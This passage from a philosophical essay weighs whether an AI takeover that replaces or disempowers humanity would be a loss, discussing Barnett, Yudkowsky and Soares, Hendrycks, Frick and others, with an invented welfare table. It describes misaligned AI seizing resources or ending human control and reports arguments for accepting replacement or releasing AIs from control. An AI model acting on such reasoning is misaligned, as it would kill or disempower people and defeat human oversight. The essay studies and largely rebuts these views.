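Barnett also argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a hidden preference for our own species. That case combines Bostrom's astronomical waste argument with the claim that delay reduces the risk from AI. Barnett objects that Bostrom's argument applies to extinction by asteroid but not to an AI takeover, because in a takeover another form of intelligent life replaces us. Barnett adds that each human generation is also replaced by one with different values, and hardly anyone calls that an existential catastrophe.

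Barnett is right that a premise is missing. Someone who counts all welfare equally can't treat human extinction as the loss of everything without some reason to think that the AIs' future would be worth much less. He accepts that a utilitarian could give such a reason by arguing that AIs won't be conscious or that a takeover would cause immense suffering, but he complains that advocates of delay seldom do so.

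Waiting can also be defended without judging whether AI rule would be worse. If unaligned AIs turn out to deserve the future, people can hand it to them later, whereas a takeover can't be undone. Barnett replies that waiting isn't neutral, because everyone now alive may die in the meantime and leave the decision to others. That is a serious objection for someone who cares mainly about present people. It matters much less to the impartial utilitarians Barnett is addressing, who give those deaths little weight compared with the whole future. For them, the harder question is whether later generations would make the decision well.

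### A standard that welcomes alien minds

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values unlike ours, and that they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They still expect most of the goals an AI might acquire to lead to a future that is terrible even by this broad standard.

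Their reason is that most possible minds don't share the standard. An AI that didn't value variety or other beings would have a reason to take all the resources within reach, which would prevent any other civilisation from existing there. Someone who wants a universe full of strange and flourishing cultures should therefore oppose giving absolute power to a mind that wants only one thing. The loss might extend to beings elsewhere, because an expanding AI could take apart the stars that other young civilisations depend on.

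They also doubt that such an AI would feel anything. Soares separately illustrates how something could achieve its ends without conscious experience, using a time machine that performs random actions, checks whether a particular outcome has occurred, and resets the universe if it hasn't. From outside, the machine would seem to overcome every obstacle cunningly, though it never thinks. Nobody could build it, and real AI systems do process information in complicated ways, so the example shows only that getting results doesn't logically require consciousness, not that advanced AI would lack it.

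In a parable in the supplement, an AI fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy some drive left over from its training. The shows are endlessly complex, but they have no audience, and the AI feels nothing. Barnett would object that an AI trained on human writing is unlikely to want anything so bizarre. But he also accepts that an AI can learn human concepts without adopting human preferences, so his objection doesn't rule out the puppet shows.

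Neither side has evidence that could settle what a superintelligence would want. Barnett recommends suspending judgement, but uncertainty doesn't make the two futures equally valuable. Suppose an AI civilisation has a 50% chance of being conscious and, if it is, an even chance of having good lives or neutral ones. The good outcome would then need to contain four times as much welfare as a human future for the two futures to have equal expected welfare. That is possible because AIs could be far more numerous than people, but they might also be far more miserable.

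### AI welfare on both sides

If AI systems can feel, a future under human rule would also contain huge numbers of them, working for people. Advocates of replacement often leave these AIs out, counting AI happiness only in the future that AIs control. In an invented example, people under human rule contribute +7 billion units on the earlier scale, and there are also 100 billion AI minds. After a takeover, there are 200 billion AI minds and no people. Each AI mind has the same welfare range as a human.

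| Average welfare of AI minds | Human rule | AI takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, because they feel nothing | +7 | 0 |
| +0.1 in both futures | +17 | +20 |
| −0.1 in both futures | −3 | −20 |
| −0.1 under human rule, +0.1 after a takeover | −3 | +20 |
| +0.1 under human rule, −0.1 after a takeover | +17 | −20 |

Human rule is better by 7 if AI welfare isn't counted. Once it is, the result ranges from 37 in favour of human rule to 23 in favour of the takeover. Human welfare then hardly affects the result, and with trillions of AI minds its effect would be negligible.

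The fourth row is the most uncomfortable for defenders of human rule, and it matches Anthis's worry about digital minds with no political power. But people could remedy this without a takeover, by treating AI systems well or not building any that can suffer. The second row shows that replacing people may gain little if AIs are treated decently in both futures.

### Hendrycks on blissful successors

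Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers that even if AIs would be blissful, accepting human extinction for their sake would be "a suicidal level of compassion". He discusses the "utility monster", an old objection to utilitarianism that AIs might make real for the first time. The monster is an imaginary being that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that maximising total welfare would mean giving it everything.

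Carl Shulman and Bostrom have discussed such beings as "super-beneficiaries". They describe a compromise in which the AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%, which would be enough to keep humanity alive. On these figures, a utilitarian would have very little to gain from replacing humanity. Hendrycks replies that nobody will control events precisely enough to guarantee such a bargain. For example, if the public voted to keep AIs permanently under human control, a utilitarian who thought this would waste most of the future's value might be tempted to release the AIs anyway, despite the danger to human survival.

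This is a fair criticism of anyone who would maximise total welfare whatever the cost, but it is less clear that many people in the industry would. The essay cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates from his own impressions that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Podcast guests may hide unpopular views, as Hendrycks suspects some AI staff do, but nothing in the study suggests that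 the public argument is mostly about whether humans deserve to survive.

Hendrycks would replace impartiality with "Eigenism", the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why parents may put their own children first, and it gives humans a reason not to surrender the world to AIs. Critics replied that people also tend to feel more connected to their own nation, race or sex, so the theory needs a way to avoid endorsing those preferences too. They added that a principle can be right even if its conclusions are unpopular, since slave owners would have found impartiality just as unwelcome.

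Even a utilitarian has little reason to welcome a takeover by misaligned AI. A universe full of happy machines is a very specific outcome, and an AI that pursued something else would produce it only by luck. Anyone who wants that outcome still has to work out how to give AI the right goals.

### Comparing is not justifying

All these comparisons concern which future would be better, not whether anyone may bring it about. A father's cruelty lowers the baseline for judging foster care, but it doesn't justify killing his family. Similarly, human wrongs could make an AI takeover a smaller loss than it would otherwise be, but they wouldn't justify causing one.

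The misanthropes mostly respect this distinction. Benatar's premise implies that people should not create new members of a destructive species, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't imply that they should kill the existing ones. Kidd describes four ways of living as a misanthrope, and only the one Kant called the "Enemy of Mankind" involves wishing people harm. The Fugitive withdraws from human society, the Activist tries to change it, and the Quietist finds a way to live with it. Misanthropes also condemn humankind collectively. Jonathan Swift claimed to detest "that animal called man" while loving John, Peter and Thomas. A takeover would kill such individuals, along with newborn children who had never harmed anything.

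Rights-based objections start from those individuals. If each person has a right not to be killed, a larger sum of happiness elsewhere doesn't cancel it. In a discussion of having children, the philosopher David DeGrazia contrasts two cases. A rescuer breaks a man's arm while pulling him from a burning car. A millionaire drops gold cubes worth $1 million each on a crowded island, and one breaks a woman's arm but makes her rich. The rescuer acts permissibly because the injury prevents a greater harm to the same man, but the millionaire does not, because the woman never agreed to risk an injury for a bonus. Replacing humanity with blissful AIs would be harder to defend than either, since the people who died would receive none of the benefit.

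A defender of animals could answer that human rule also violates rights, tens of billions of times a year, and that we may use force to protect victims who can't protect themselves. But defensive force has to be necessary and aimed at those responsible. Killing every human isn't necessary to close the farms, and it would kill people who had spent their lives trying to close them. A misaligned AI also wouldn't be acting to defend the animals.

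Most developers would be choosing to build an AI that might attempt a takeover, rather than choosing the takeover itself, so Häggström's objection about consent applies to them. About half of the takeovers Christiano imagines would leave most people alive but without control over their future. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves would consider that wrong even if the AI ruled more kindly than humans had.

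### The value of humanity as such

One can also object to replacement without appealing to the rights of people alive now. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has value for its own sake, because of capacities such as rational thought, moral understanding and artistic creation. In his view, this gives us a reason to ensure humanity survives, but not to create as many people as possible. Frick can therefore condemn extinction without accepting the total utilitarian calculation that favours blissful AIs.

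Elizabeth Finneron-Burns disagrees about what makes extinction wrong. On her view, an act is wrong because some individual could reasonably object to the principle behind it. People who never come to exist can't object, and the disappearance of intelligent life doesn't in itself injure anyone. Extinction is wrong when it kills people early, makes them suffer or fills them with despair. If it happened because everyone freely decided not to have children, it need not wrong anybody.

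Both views condemn a violent takeover, but they disagree about a gentle one. Suppose people lived long and happy lives among AIs, gradually stopped having children, and died out. Finneron-Burns would find nothing wrong with this if nobody had been harmed or coerced. Frick would see a loss, unless the AIs had the capacities that make humanity valuable. If they did, it would be hard to identify any loss other than the species itself.

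Barnett offers a thought experiment about how much people care about the survival of the human species. In one future, everyone alive enjoys another century in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone alive has two years of misery and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes their place. Barnett expects most people to prefer the first, although it ends the human species. He is probably right, but in his example the species survives only if everyone alive suffers extremely. It doesn't show whether people would accept a delay of a few years for the sake of humanity's survival.
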